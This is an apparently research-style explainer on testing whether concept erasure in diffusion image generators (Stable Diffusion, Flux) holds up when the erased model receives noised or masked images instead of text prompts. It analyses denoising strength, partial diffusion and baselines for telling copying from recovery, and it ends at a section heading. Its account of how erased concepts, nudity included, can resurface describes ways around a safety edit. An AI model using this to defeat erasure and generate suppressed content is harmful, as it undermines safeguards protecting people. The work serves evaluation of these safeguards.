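# Regenerating Erased Concepts by Image-to-Image Translation and Inpainting

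## How image-to-image translation, inpainting and concept erasure work

Concept erasure edits a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as an artist's style, a class of object, a person's likeness or nudity. The generators are mostly text-to-image models, which turn a written prompt into a picture. Researchers usually test the edited generator, called the erased model, by prompting it with the concept's name and counting how often the concept still appears. But most of these generators also accept images. A user can supply a photograph of a church, cover it with noise or mask out part of it, and have the model produce a finished image from what remains. An erased model that draws no church for the prompt "church" might still complete one from half a steeple, and testing it only with text prompts would not show whether it does.

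Researchers are interested in erasure largely because the alternatives are weak. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in most erasure research, first came with a filter that censored explicit images. The code and the weights (the numbers learned in training) were both public, so users could switch the filter off. The developers then trained version 2.0 on filtered data, which took 150,000 hours of GPU time. It still produced explicit images. Using an automatic detector on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) counted 417 images with exposed body parts from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Editing the weights takes far less computation than retraining and leaves no separate filter to remove.

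### How a diffusion model makes an image

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that Stable Diffusion follows. An autoencoder converts images to and from a compressed form called a latent. Its encoder shrinks each side of the image by a fixed factor. With a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with a few numbers at each position. The decoder turns a latent back into an image with little visible loss. Everything else happens on latents, which takes much less computation than working on pixels.

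The central part is the denoiser, a network that predicts the noise in a noisy latent. In Stable Diffusion it is a U-Net, which shrinks its input through a series of layers and then expands it again. To train it, developers take the latent $z_0$ of a real picture, pick a step $t$ at random, and mix in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad \alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1.$$

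At small $t$ the mixture is nearly all picture, and at the last step $T$ it is nearly all noise. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, write the same process as a chain of small steps, each of which shrinks the image by a factor $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$ and adds noise of variance $\beta_t$. Multiplying the shrinkage factors together gives $\alpha_t$. The denoiser receives $z_t$, the step number and a representation $c$ of the caption, and training reduces the squared error of its guess:

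$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2.$$

Rearranging the mixing formula turns the predicted noise into an estimate of the clean latent, $(z_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$, at every step. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, then repeatedly runs the denoiser and removes part of the predicted noise, typically for 25 to 1,000 steps. The decoder then converts the final latent into an image.

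The prompt enters through a text encoder, usually that of CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. The encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word, and these reach the denoiser through layers known as cross-attention. At each position in the image, a matrix $W_q$ turns the local image features into a query $q$. Two further matrices turn each text vector $c_i$ into a key $k_i = W_k c_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v c_i$. The layer compares the query with all the keys and returns a weighted average of the values:

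$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $K$ and $V$ stack the keys and values and $d$ is their length. A position whose query matches the key for "steeple" thus receives mostly the value for "steeple". The queries come from the picture, and only the keys and values come from the text. The denoiser's other layers, the convolutions and the self-attention in which positions of the image exchange information with one another, take no direct input from the prompt.

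In practice the prompt's effect is too weak unless the sampler amplifies it. The standard method is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replace the caption with an empty one, $\varnothing$, at random, so that a single network learns to denoise both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation the sampler computes both predictions and extrapolates from one through the other:

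$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)].$$

Here $s$ is the guidance scale, which Ho and Salimans write as $1 + w$. When $s = 0$, the prompt has no effect, and when $s = 1$, the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values push the image further towards whatever distinguishes pictures with that caption from pictures in general, but reduce variety. The prompt affects the prediction only through the bracket, so if the predictions with and without the prompt are the same, the bracket is zero and changing $s$ has no effect. This matters for some of the erasure methods below.

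### Image-to-image translation

Denoising need not begin from pure noise. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, showed that a sampler can start partway down the schedule from a noisy version of a picture that the user supplies. Their main application was turning crude paintings of a few coloured strokes into realistic photographs. The method needs no training of its own, and in a latent model it has four steps:

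1. The encoder turns the supplied image into a latent $z_0$.
2. The sampler chooses a starting step $t_0$ and adds the right amount of noise for that step in one go, $z_{t_0} = \alpha_{t_0} z_0 + \sigma_{t_0}\epsilon$. The denoiser has not yet run.
3. The denoiser removes the noise step by step from $t_0$ down to zero, under whatever prompt the user gives, including an empty one.
4. The decoder turns the result into a picture.

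Denoising strength is $t_0$ as a fraction of the whole noise schedule. In common implementations with a 50-step schedule, a strength of 0.6 skips the first 20 steps and runs the remaining 30. Higher strengths preserve less of the supplied image. A strength of 0 returns that image, while a strength of 1 starts from almost pure noise and is nearly the same as ordinary generation. Meng and colleagues found that values from 0.3 to 0.6 suited reasonable stroke paintings, but that a blank white canvas required more because it is far from any realistic picture.

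Image-to-image translation uses the same denoiser as text-to-image generation, so anyone who has an erased model can use it to translate images without changing its weights.

### Two ways to inpaint

Inpainting fills a masked region of an image so that it fits the visible rest. An ordinary text-to-image model can do it if the sampler keeps putting the visible part back. Meng and colleagues give this as a masked version of SDEdit. Let $M$ be 1 where the model may draw and 0 where the picture must stay as it is. At each step the sampler takes the denoiser's latest result, takes a copy of the supplied image with fresh noise at the matching level, and joins them:

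$$z_t \leftarrow M \odot z_t^{\text{denoised}} + (1-M)\odot(\alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t\epsilon),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. Whatever the denoiser did to the visible region, the sampler discards. Since the copy carries less noise each time, the visible region ends up as it was in the supplied image. The new content fits its surroundings because convolution and self-attention carry information across the edge of the mask at every step.

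Meng and colleagues designed SDEdit for image editing, so the region inside the mask starts as the user's strokes or pasted patches with noise added. If the sampler starts below full strength, traces of the content under the mask remain at the first step. An experimenter who wants the model to generate the region from scratch has to blank it first or start from full noise.

Alternatively, developers can train a denoiser specifically to fill holes. Rombach and colleagues' design allows extra inputs by concatenation, stacking them onto the noisy latent as additional channels. For inpainting, these channels hold the mask and the latent of the supplied image with the region blanked out. The model therefore receives the surroundings without noise at every step. The resetting method starts with surroundings as noisy as everything else, so the layout of the filled region may take shape before they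 become clear.

A denoiser trained with masks for inpainting has its own weights, so erasing a concept from the text-to-image model does not change it. To test an erasure with such a denoiser, a researcher must either repeat the erasure on it or transfer the edited weights into it. The result then describes the modified inpainting model as much as the original erased model.

### Seven methods of erasure

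*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts erasure methods into fine-tuning, closed-form edits that calculate new weights directly, and interventions at generation time that leave the weights unchanged. The experiments on supplied images mostly test seven methods that change weights.

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, comes from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues. It fine-tunes the model so that its prediction for the concept's name matches a target computed from a frozen copy of the unerased model:

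$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing)].$$

This is the guidance formula with a negative scale, so the prompt "Van Gogh" now steers away from Van Gogh. **ESD-x** changes only the cross-attention weights. **ESD-u** changes only the denoiser's other weights and erases more broadly. In the original tests, it also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from pictures in the style of other painters.

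**UCE**, or Unified Concept Editing, needs no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, solve for new key and value matrices $W$ that treat the text vector $c_i$ of each erased concept as if it were some harmless substitute $c_i^*$ (the vector for "art" in place of an artist's name, say), while a list of other concepts $c_j$ keeps its old outputs:

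$$\min_W \sum_i \|Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_j \|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2.$$

The solution is an explicit formula that takes less than a minute to apply and changes only the weights $W_k$ and $W_v$ in the cross-attention layers.

**RECE** repeats UCE's edit to $W_k$ and $W_v$. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that after UCE, one can calculate a different text vector $c'$ for which the new matrices give nearly the old output, $W^{\text{new}}c' \approx W^{\text{old}}c$, and that this vector brings the concept back. RECE erases $c'$ as well, then looks for the next such vector, and so on. The whole process takes about three seconds.

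**Gradient ascent** is the bluntest of the seven methods. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) reverse the sign of the ordinary training loss on 500 pictures of the concept, so each update makes the denoiser worse at restoring them. They don't report restricting the updates to particular layers. They stop after 60 updates, or 10 for two of the concepts, because longer runs ruin the model in general.

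Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, first fine-tune the denoiser to produce the concept more readily. They then subtract a multiple of the resulting change in weights, called the **task vector**, from the original weights. The subtraction can cover the whole U-Net or only some of its weights.

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) erases a concept in two stages. The first alternates between erasing the concept and searching for text vectors that bring it back, which yields a collection of adversarial prompts. The second discards the model damaged by this process, returns to the original, and fine-tunes its denoiser once to steer away from the whole collection. The training objective includes a harmless anchor concept to protect the model's other concepts. The search covers only text vectors, not images.

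These methods date from 2023 to 2025 but remain in use. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (October 2026) still uses ESD, UCE and STEREO for comparison, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) proposes another closed-form edit of the cross-attention weights. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) points out that most evaluations of training-based erasure used older U-Net models. The method it proposes, built for newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, replaces a layer between the text encoder and the rest of the network, so it too acts on the text before it reaches the picture.

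### Why erasing a word may leave the picture alone

Text enters the denoiser through the keys and values of cross-attention, whereas a supplied image enters as the latent and passes through every convolution, self-attention layer and query matrix, none of which UCE or RECE changes. If the latent encodes a moderately noisy image of a church and the prompt is "a photo", the erased model should predict almost the same noise as the unerased model, because the edit aims to leave the keys and values for such a prompt unchanged. Removing that noise gives back a church. Even the prompt "church" may not prevent this. If UCE has mapped "church" onto the empty prompt, the bracket in the guidance formula is close to zero and the model denoises as if there were no prompt. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues found that self-attention in the unerased model contributed to the features of a car whether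 or not the prompt contained the word "car", while the contribution of cross-attention depended on the word. They offered ESD-u for this reason. But ESD-u still takes its training target from the concept's name, and any effect on images under other prompts is a side effect of that training.

Pham and colleagues found that erasure was similarly narrow for text inputs. Text vectors far from the one for "Van Gogh" could still make an ESD model produce his style, and they concluded that such erasures affect only a small region around the concept's name. Lu and colleagues distinguish more generally between avoidance, in which the edit redirects the prompt but leaves the model able to draw the concept, and removal, in which the edit makes the concept itself an unlikely output. In their account, ESD and UCE lean towards avoidance and gradient ascent towards removal. This distinction is a hypothesis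 about how the edits work, and supplying a picture is one of the more direct ways to test it because a picture does not depend on the redirected words.

### Measuring whether the concept is there

In this literature, classifier accuracy is the share of generated images for which an image classifier's top label is the concept. Lu and colleagues use ResNet-50, a standard classifier, trained on Imagenette, a small set of photographs from ImageNet whose classes include churches, golf balls, garbage trucks and French horns. High accuracy on an erased concept means the erasure failed. The classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so it may label a plain stone hall a church because no other label is closer.

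The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP converts both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, usually multiplied by 100. For a garbage truck, Lu and colleagues compare the output image with the phrase "a picture of a garbage truck". According to their appendix, they also use CLIP similarity instead of a classifier for artistic styles, so the CLIP score and the classification result for Van Gogh are hardly independent.

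A CLIP score of 24 can belong to a concept that has almost disappeared, because most of the useful range lies between about 20 and 31. In Lu and colleagues' tests with ordinary prompts, concepts that UCE was not meant to affect scored 31.2 on average, and the classifier recognised 75.0 percent of them. Erased concepts scored 19.6 after STEREO, with none recognised, and 24.3 after gradient ascent, with 0.6 percent recognised.

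Both measures detect whether a concept is present, but not where it came from. With a text prompt that hardly matters, since any church in the output must have come from the model. With a supplied image, the concept could have come from either the model or the image. Suppose a photograph of a golf ball on grass is given so much noise that only a pale disc remains, which could equally be an egg or a mushroom. If the erased model returns a ball with dimples, it has added features of the concept that the supplied image did not determine, which is recovery. If the noise was light and the dimples were still faintly visible, the model only had to clean them up. That is copying, and a denoiser could do it with no particular ability to draw golf balls. The classifier would label both outputs "golf ball". Masked pictures raise a similar difficulty, since a model that can draw walls and roofs in general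 might extend half a church plausibly without any ability specific to churches. The experiments therefore have to establish how much of the concept the supplied image still contained, and whether the erased model produced more than that.

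## Theory: what denoising strength leaves of the supplied image

Whether an erased model copies a concept from the supplied image or recovers it depends first on how much of that image survives the noise. Denoising strength controls this amount, but not proportionally. In Stable Diffusion, the image makes up less than a third of the denoiser's input at a strength of 0.5, and less than a twentieth at 0.8.

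### How much of the picture survives

Write $\bar\alpha_t$ for $\alpha_t^2$. The mixing formula then becomes

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

Stable Diffusion scales its latents so that their values have a variance of about 1, like the noise. The mixture therefore also has a variance of about 1, of which the picture contributes $\bar\alpha_t$ and the noise $1-\bar\alpha_t$. Dividing one by the other gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

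$$\mathrm{SNR}_t = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

Each small step of the noising process multiplies $\bar\alpha$ by $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the variance of the noise it adds. Stable Diffusion 1.x has 1,000 such steps, and $\sqrt\beta$ rises in a straight line from $\sqrt{0.00085}\approx 0.0292$ to $\sqrt{0.012}\approx 0.1095$. Because every $\beta$ is small, $\ln(1-\beta)$ is close to $-\beta$, and an integral can replace the long product. With $r(s) = 0.0292 + 0.0804\,s$ for a strength $s$,

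$$\ln\bar\alpha(s) \approx -1000\int_0^s r(u)^2\,du = -1000\,\frac{r(s)^3 - r(0)^3}{3\times 0.0804}.$$

At $s=0.5$ this comes to about $-1.28$, so $\bar\alpha$ is 0.28. The other strengths follow in the same way. (Software rounds the starting point to the nearest step it will actually run, which shifts the values slightly.)

| Strength | Share of variance from the picture, $\bar\alpha$ | Signal-to-noise ratio | Width of the smallest patch that stands out, in pixels |
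|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 2.1 | about 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.38 | about 26 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.19 | about 36 |
| 0.75 | 0.057 | 0.060 | about 65 |
| 0.8 | 0.037 | 0.039 | about 81 |
| 0.9 | 0.014 | 0.015 | about 133 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | about 234 |

The widths in the last column are rough estimates for an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Noise is independent between latent positions, so averaging over $n$ positions divides it by $\sqrt n$, while a feature that is uniform over those positions keeps its full size. A feature that differs from its surroundings by one standard deviation of the latent values therefore exceeds the averaged noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{SNR}}$. A factor of 2 requires $n = 4/\mathrm{SNR}$ positions, each covering 8 by 8 pixels. The widths are not hard limits, because the calculation uses only one of the latent's several channels and ignores everything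 the denoiser has learned about images.

The order in which things disappear is more reliable than the exact widths. Fine detail, such as the dimples of a golf ball or the lettering on a truck, goes first. The outlines of objects last longer, and the overall layout and large areas of colour last longest. Even a strength of 1 leaves a trace of the image, because a tint that shifts one channel of the latent by a standard deviation is still more than four times as large as the noise when both are averaged over all 4,096 positions.

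Artistic styles are a difficult case because they have features at every scale. The blue and yellow palette of *The Starry Night* and its big swirls survive denoising strengths that wipe out individual brushstrokes. An output with the right palette and swirls may have got both from the supplied image.

### What an ideal denoiser does with the remainder

Training minimises squared error, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is an average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. A perfectly trained denoiser would therefore estimate the clean latent as

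$$\mathbb{E}[z_0\mid z_t,c] = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i\mid c)\,e^{-\|z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\;x_i}{\sum_i p(x_i\mid c)\,e^{-\|z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}},$$

where the $x_i$ are all the pictures it considers possible. The factor $p(x_i\mid c)$ is what the model learned in training, namely how common such a picture is under prompt $c$. The exponential is large when $x_i$, suitably shrunk, lies close to the noisy latent.

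Comparing just two candidates makes the compromise easier to see. Let $A$ be the supplied image and $B$ some alternative, with a distance $D$ between their latents. Substituting $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}A + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid z_t,c)}{P(B\mid z_t,c)} = \ln\frac{p(A\mid c)}{p(B\mid c)} + \frac{\mathrm{SNR}_t D^2}{2} + \sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}_t}\,D\,\xi,$$

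where $\xi$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 that depends on the particular noise. The first term on the right is the model's prior preference, which erasure is meant to change. The second is the evidence from the picture, and no edit to the model affects it.

With little noise, the evidence from the supplied image far outweighs the prior, so the model has to copy the image. An erasure that made golf balls a million times less likely would lower the first term by only 13.8, while at a strength of 0.25 the evidence for a large, distinct object is in the hundreds. With nearly total noise, the evidence shrinks towards zero and the prior determines the output. Since the prior depends on the prompt, the experiment is then an ordinary text-to-image test that starts from tinted noise. The supplied image can reveal surviving knowledge only at intermediate strengths, where it suggests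 the concept but does not determine the output.

The position of that range depends on $D$, which differs from feature to feature. A strength at which noise hides the ball's dimples may leave its outline clear. Copying therefore stops at different strengths for different features, so a claim of recovery should name the features the model is said to have recovered.

Real systems depart from this ideal. A network learns edges, surfaces and repeating textures that many objects share, rather than a list of possible pictures with exact probabilities, so it can clean up a lightly noised golf ball even if its training data included none. Classifier-free guidance with a scale of 7.5 in effect counts the prompt's influence 7.5 times, so the prompt can outweigh the supplied image at lower strengths than the formula suggests. When the noise is heavy, the denoiser's average is usually a blur. The sampler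 produces a sharp picture only by repeating the estimate at lower and lower noise, which narrows the candidates each time.

### SDEdit's measurements

Meng and colleagues measured the trade-off between realism and faithfulness in 2021, before any of the seven erasure methods existed. They turned photographs of churches into simulated stroke paintings by smoothing them heavily and reducing each to six colours. They then ran SDEdit on the paintings from eleven starting points $t_0$ (0.01 and every tenth from 0.1 to 1). They measured realism with the Kernel Inception Distance, which compares the features of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and faithfulness by the squared difference between the output and the painting. As $t_0$ rose, the outputs became more realistic and less faithful. They recommended a range of 0.3 to 0.6 as a compromise, and suggested that users could find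 a better value by repeatedly halving the interval, each time deciding whether the result should be more realistic or more faithful.

In the experiment, the model clearly added detail that the picture lacked. A six-colour painting has no masonry or window tracery, so any that appeared in the output came from the denoiser. But that denoiser was trained only on churches, so it could only turn the strokes into a church. A general model given the same brown blocks and an empty prompt might draw a barn or a cliff.

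Meng and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the output can move. For a version of the process that adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ without shrinking the picture, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|x - \mathrm{SDEdit}(x)\|^2 \le \sigma^2\left(C\sigma^2 + d + 2\sqrt{-d\ln\delta} - 2\ln\delta\right).$$

Here $x$ is the supplied image, $d$ is the number of values in it, and $C$ is an upper limit on the squared length of the model's score, its estimate of the direction in which images become more probable. (The proof measures distance from the noised image rather than from $x$, but correcting for this changes only the constants.) The inequality holds for any denoiser whose score stays within the limit $C$, however it was trained. When $\sigma$ is small and the supplied image shows a church, an erased model, an unerased model and a model never trained on churches must all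 return an image close to it. At high noise, the bound is too loose to imply anything about what the model will draw.

The recommended range of 0.3 to 0.6 should not be carried over to tests of erasure. For the churches, Meng and colleagues used a schedule in which $\bar\alpha = e^{-0.1t-9.95t^2}$, which gives 0.40 at $t_0=0.3$ and 0.026 at $t_0=0.6$. Stable Diffusion 1.x reaches those noise levels at strengths of about 0.42 and 0.84. This conversion is imperfect because their model worked directly on images of 256 by 256 pixels. A shape that fills a given share of the frame covers sixteen times as many positions in those images as in Stable Diffusion's latent, so at equal $\bar\alpha$ it stands out about four times as clearly. They also chose the range to give users attractive edits, for which copying the layout is an advantage.

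### The claim that some handover point always restores the concept

*Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of reasoning to erasure. In its test, called partial diffusion, the unerased model runs the first denoising steps on a prompt for the concept, and the erased model runs the rest. The ratio $\psi$ sets the unerased model's share of the steps. The paper states two propositions about the result.

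According to the first, there is always some ratio between 0 and 1 at which the erased model restores the concept with high probability. The proof uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Pure noise carries almost no information about the concept and the finished image carries a good deal, so at some point along the way the information must pass any threshold between the two. The proof has the erased model take over there. It then assumes that the model is able to get from the latent at that point to the concept, and concludes that it will do so with high probability.

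That assumption is what is in dispute. The definition of the critical point is also wrong if read literally. It selects the smallest $t$ at which the information exceeds the threshold, but $t$ counts down to 0 at the finished image, so it selects the finished image itself. The definition was presumably meant to select the earliest such point in the generation.

The proposition is still true, but trivially. If the unerased model runs 99 of 100 steps on the prompt "church", more than 99 percent of the latent's variance is picture, and the erased model has one step left to remove the remaining noise. The output will contain a church unless the edit has broken the denoiser altogether. A model never trained on churches would give the same result, so the existence of such a ratio cannot distinguish a failed erasure from a perfect one. To be informative, the proposition would have to specify how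 early the erased model can take over and still produce the concept, and compare the erased model with one that never learned it.

The second proposition is more ambitious: an erased model keeps the ability to generate the concept from any latent that contains significant information about it. Sharma and colleagues argue that erasure changes the weights only slightly. If $f_\theta$ turns a noisy latent into a finished image using weights $\theta$, then

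$$\|f_\theta(z_t) - f_{\theta^*}(z_t)\| \le L\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|$$

for some constant $L$, and a small change in weights must produce a small change in the image.

The argument depends on the size of $L$, which the paper does not estimate. The function runs the denoiser many times, and each run can enlarge differences from the one before, so $L$ may be enormous. The argument also implies something false. If a small edit could never change the output substantially, the erased model should still draw a church from pure noise when the prompt says "church", but successful erasures prevent this. The problem is easy to miss because $f_\theta$ omits the prompt. The proof also claims that erasure affects how prompts map to the initial noise and not the denoising itself, but in Stable Diffusion the initial noise is random and the prompt acts inside the denoiser.

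A narrower version is plausible for edits such as UCE, which should leave the denoiser's predictions under an empty prompt almost unchanged. The proof does not extend this to gradient ascent, which trains the denoiser directly on pictures of the concept, and the two methods behave very differently in the completion experiments of Lu and colleagues.

Sharma and colleagues ran an experiment close to the missing comparison. They fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion on flowers including desert roses and another on flowers without them. The second copy also drew desert roses if it took over after the first had run about 55 percent of the steps. This is consistent with a model copying what is already in the picture when the noise is light. But both copies started from Stable Diffusion, which may already have been able to draw desert roses, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the flower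 came from the half-finished picture.

### Converting between the papers' settings

The published ratios do not all relate to denoising strength in the same way. In Sharma and colleagues' algorithm, a higher ratio means that the unerased model does more of the denoising and passes on a clearer picture, so strength is $1-\psi$. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, use the same symbol and credit the same test, but they add noise to a finished picture up to a fraction $\psi$ of the schedule, so a higher ratio means a noisier picture and strength is $\psi$.

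| Test | Published setting | What the erased model receives | Strength | $\bar\alpha$ at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Ratio 0.25 | Generation after 25 of 100 steps | 0.75 | 0.057 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Ratio 0.55 | Generation after 55 of 100 steps | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Lu and colleagues | $t=5$ | Generation after 5 of 50 steps | 0.9 | 0.014 |
| Lu and colleagues | $t=10$ | Generation after 10 of 50 steps | 0.8 | 0.037 |
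| Deng and colleagues | Ratio 0.6 | Finished picture with noise added | 0.6 | 0.16 |

Deng and colleagues describe 0.6 as the default of the earlier test, but the ratios Sharma and colleagues list stop at 0.55. In Sharma and colleagues' algorithm, 0.6 would mean a strength of 0.4, with $\bar\alpha$ at 0.43 instead of 0.16. The confusion arises because the algorithm counts $\psi$ from the start of generation, while the proof of the first proposition uses it to index the noise level, as Deng and colleagues do.

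The last column applies to Stable Diffusion 1.x and Stable Diffusion XL, which use the same schedule, but not to Flux, which mixes image and noise linearly as $(1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$. Before any adjustment to Flux's schedule, a denoising strength of 0.6 gives it a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.44, more than twice Stable Diffusion's 0.19.

### A half-finished generation is not a noised picture

At equal denoising strength, a half-finished generation and a noised photograph have the same nominal noise level. Latents from half-finished generations would also have the same distribution as noised pictures of the concept if the denoiser were perfect, the sampler added the right amount of fresh noise at each step, and no guidance were used, but experiments do not meet these conditions.

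Take DDIM, a common sampler that adds no fresh noise. Each step builds the next latent from the denoiser's current estimate of the clean picture, $\hat z_0$, and its estimate of the noise, $\hat\epsilon$:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon.$$

After 5 of 50 steps, $\hat z_0$ is still a blurred average of many possible pictures. It may show a pale disc on green, without dimples. A finished photograph noised to a strength of 0.9 still contains every dimple, though far too faintly to make out one by one. The noise added to the photograph is fresh and independent of its content, whereas the noise in the partial generation handed to the erased model derives from the starting noise. Together with the prompt, that starting noise had already determined the particular golf ball that the unerased model would have produced.

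Sharma and colleagues use a guidance scale of 7.5, which pushes the early steps towards what is most typical of the prompt, so the layout at handover may suggest the concept more strongly than an average photograph would. They also keep the prompt for the concept after the handover, whereas Deng and colleagues give the erased model an empty prompt. A half-finished generation has no supplied image to compare the output with, so the experimenter has to produce a comparison image by letting the unerased model finish from the same latent.

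Neither test is harder in every respect. The half-finished generation supplies less fine detail, but its layout may be more typical, and it is the kind of input the model normally processes. A low recovery rate in one kind of test therefore does not guarantee a low rate in the other at the same strength.

### What to compare at each strength

The output depends on information from the supplied image, on what the model learned, and on how well its denoiser works in general. A single concept score combines all three effects, in proportions that change with denoising strength. To separate them, an experimenter needs four comparisons at every strength, with the same noise, prompt, guidance scale and sampler throughout.

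The unerased model's result is the best that can be expected of the erased model. If the unerased model also turns the noised golf ball into a mushroom, too little of the ball remained for any model to complete, and the erased model's failure is not evidence of erasure.

A model never trained on the concept provides the lower baseline, because whatever it produces must come from the supplied image and from general knowledge of how pictures look. This is also the hardest comparison to obtain. Most laboratories cannot train a system the size of Stable Diffusion from scratch for each concept, and fine-tuning an existing one leaves the same doubt as with the desert roses. They could instead train a small model on a restricted set of pictures, or run the unerased model on pictures of an invented object, which it cannot have seen, to find the denoising strength at which it stops reproducing the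 object's distinctive parts. The second method gives only an estimate, because an invented object may be easier or harder to denoise than a golf ball.

If $U$, $N$ and $E$ are the rates at which the concept appears in the outputs of the unerased, never-trained and erased models at strength $s$, the share of the knowledge that has survived is roughly

$$R(s) = \frac{E(s)-N(s)}{U(s)-N(s)}.$$

This fraction is 0 for an erased model that does no better than one without the concept and 1 for an erased model that does as well as the original. The denominator is as important as the result. At low strengths, $U$ and $N$ are both high because every model copies the supplied image. At high strengths with an empty prompt, both are low because neither the image nor the prompt provides information about the concept. In either case the fraction is close to zero divided by zero, so it isn't meaningful however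 many images the experiment uses.

The erased model should also process pictures of unrelated things at the same strengths, because an edit can lower $E$ by damaging the denoiser in general, which produces a concept score like that of a thorough erasure. Lu and colleagues prompted each erased model for the twelve other concepts in their study, generating ten images per concept. The classifier recognised only 52.2 percent of the images after gradient ascent and 52.8 percent after STEREO, compared with 75.0 percent after UCE. They generated these images from text, so the results don't show whether the damage extends to completing half-finished pictures of the other concepts.

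Finally, the experimenter has to measure how similar each output is to the supplied image, both overall and in the features that define the concept. A dimpled ball whose dimples match those in the photograph is probably a copy. Repeating the test with different noise makes this more precise, because features determined by the picture will stay the same across runs while features the model added will vary. If the ball stays in the same position but its dimples are arranged differently each time, the ball came from the picture and the model added the dimples.

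### Illustration: a golf ball at three strengths

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A photograph shows a white golf ball, 128 pixels across, on a lawn, so the ball covers about 200 positions of the latent. If the ball differs from the grass by one standard deviation at each position, the squared distance between the photograph and an empty lawn is $D^2 = 200$. The dimples are fainter. If they differ from a smooth white surface by 0.3 standard deviations at each position, the squared distance between the photograph and the same scene with a smooth ball is $D^2 = 200\times 0.09 = 18$.

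Assume that the prompt is empty and that the unerased model assigns prior odds of 1 to 100 to a pale disc at that spot, with dimpled and smooth equally likely if a disc is present. A model never trained on golf balls assigns the same odds to a disc but odds of only 1 to 10,000 to dimples. The evidence term $\mathrm{SNR}\,D^2/2$ then gives typical odds, ignoring variation between noise samples.

**At strength 0.25**, the signal-to-noise ratio is 2.1. The ball is still unmistakable, and the evidence favours dimples over a smooth surface by more than 100 million to 1. That outweighs prior odds of 1 to 10,000 for dimples, so both models return a dimpled ball. For the erased model, this result shows only that its denoiser works. Even if a classifier labelled every output "golf ball", its results would reflect the supplied photograph.

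**At strength 0.75**, the ratio is down to 0.06. The evidence for a disc is about 400 to 1, enough to turn odds of 1 to 100 into 4 to 1 in favour, but the evidence for dimples is less than 2 to 1. The unerased model draws a dimpled ball about half the time. The never-trained model usually draws something round and white, but almost never with dimples. An erased model's outputs at this strength therefore show what the edit did. If it affected only the words "golf ball", dimples will appear about as often as in the unerased model, arranged differently for each draw of noise. If it removed the concept, the model will draw eggs, mushrooms or plain white balls on the lawn.

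At **strength 0.9**, the evidence for a disc is only about 4 to 1, too little to overcome prior odds of 1 to 100, so both models mostly draw grass. The unerased model draws a dimpled ball about twice in a hundred attempts. With the prompt "golf ball", it would draw the ball again, but it would also draw one when given a photograph of an empty lawn.

The useful range of strengths depends on assumptions such as how strongly the detail contrasts with its surroundings. At a strength of 0.6, the evidence for these faint dimples is about 6 to 1, so the two models still differ sharply. But if the ball had bold stripes that contrasted with its surface as strongly as the ball does with the grass, the evidence for them at 0.6 would exceed 100 million to 1, and a model that had never seen a striped ball would copy the stripes.

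## Experiments in which an erased model finishes a picture begun by the unerased one

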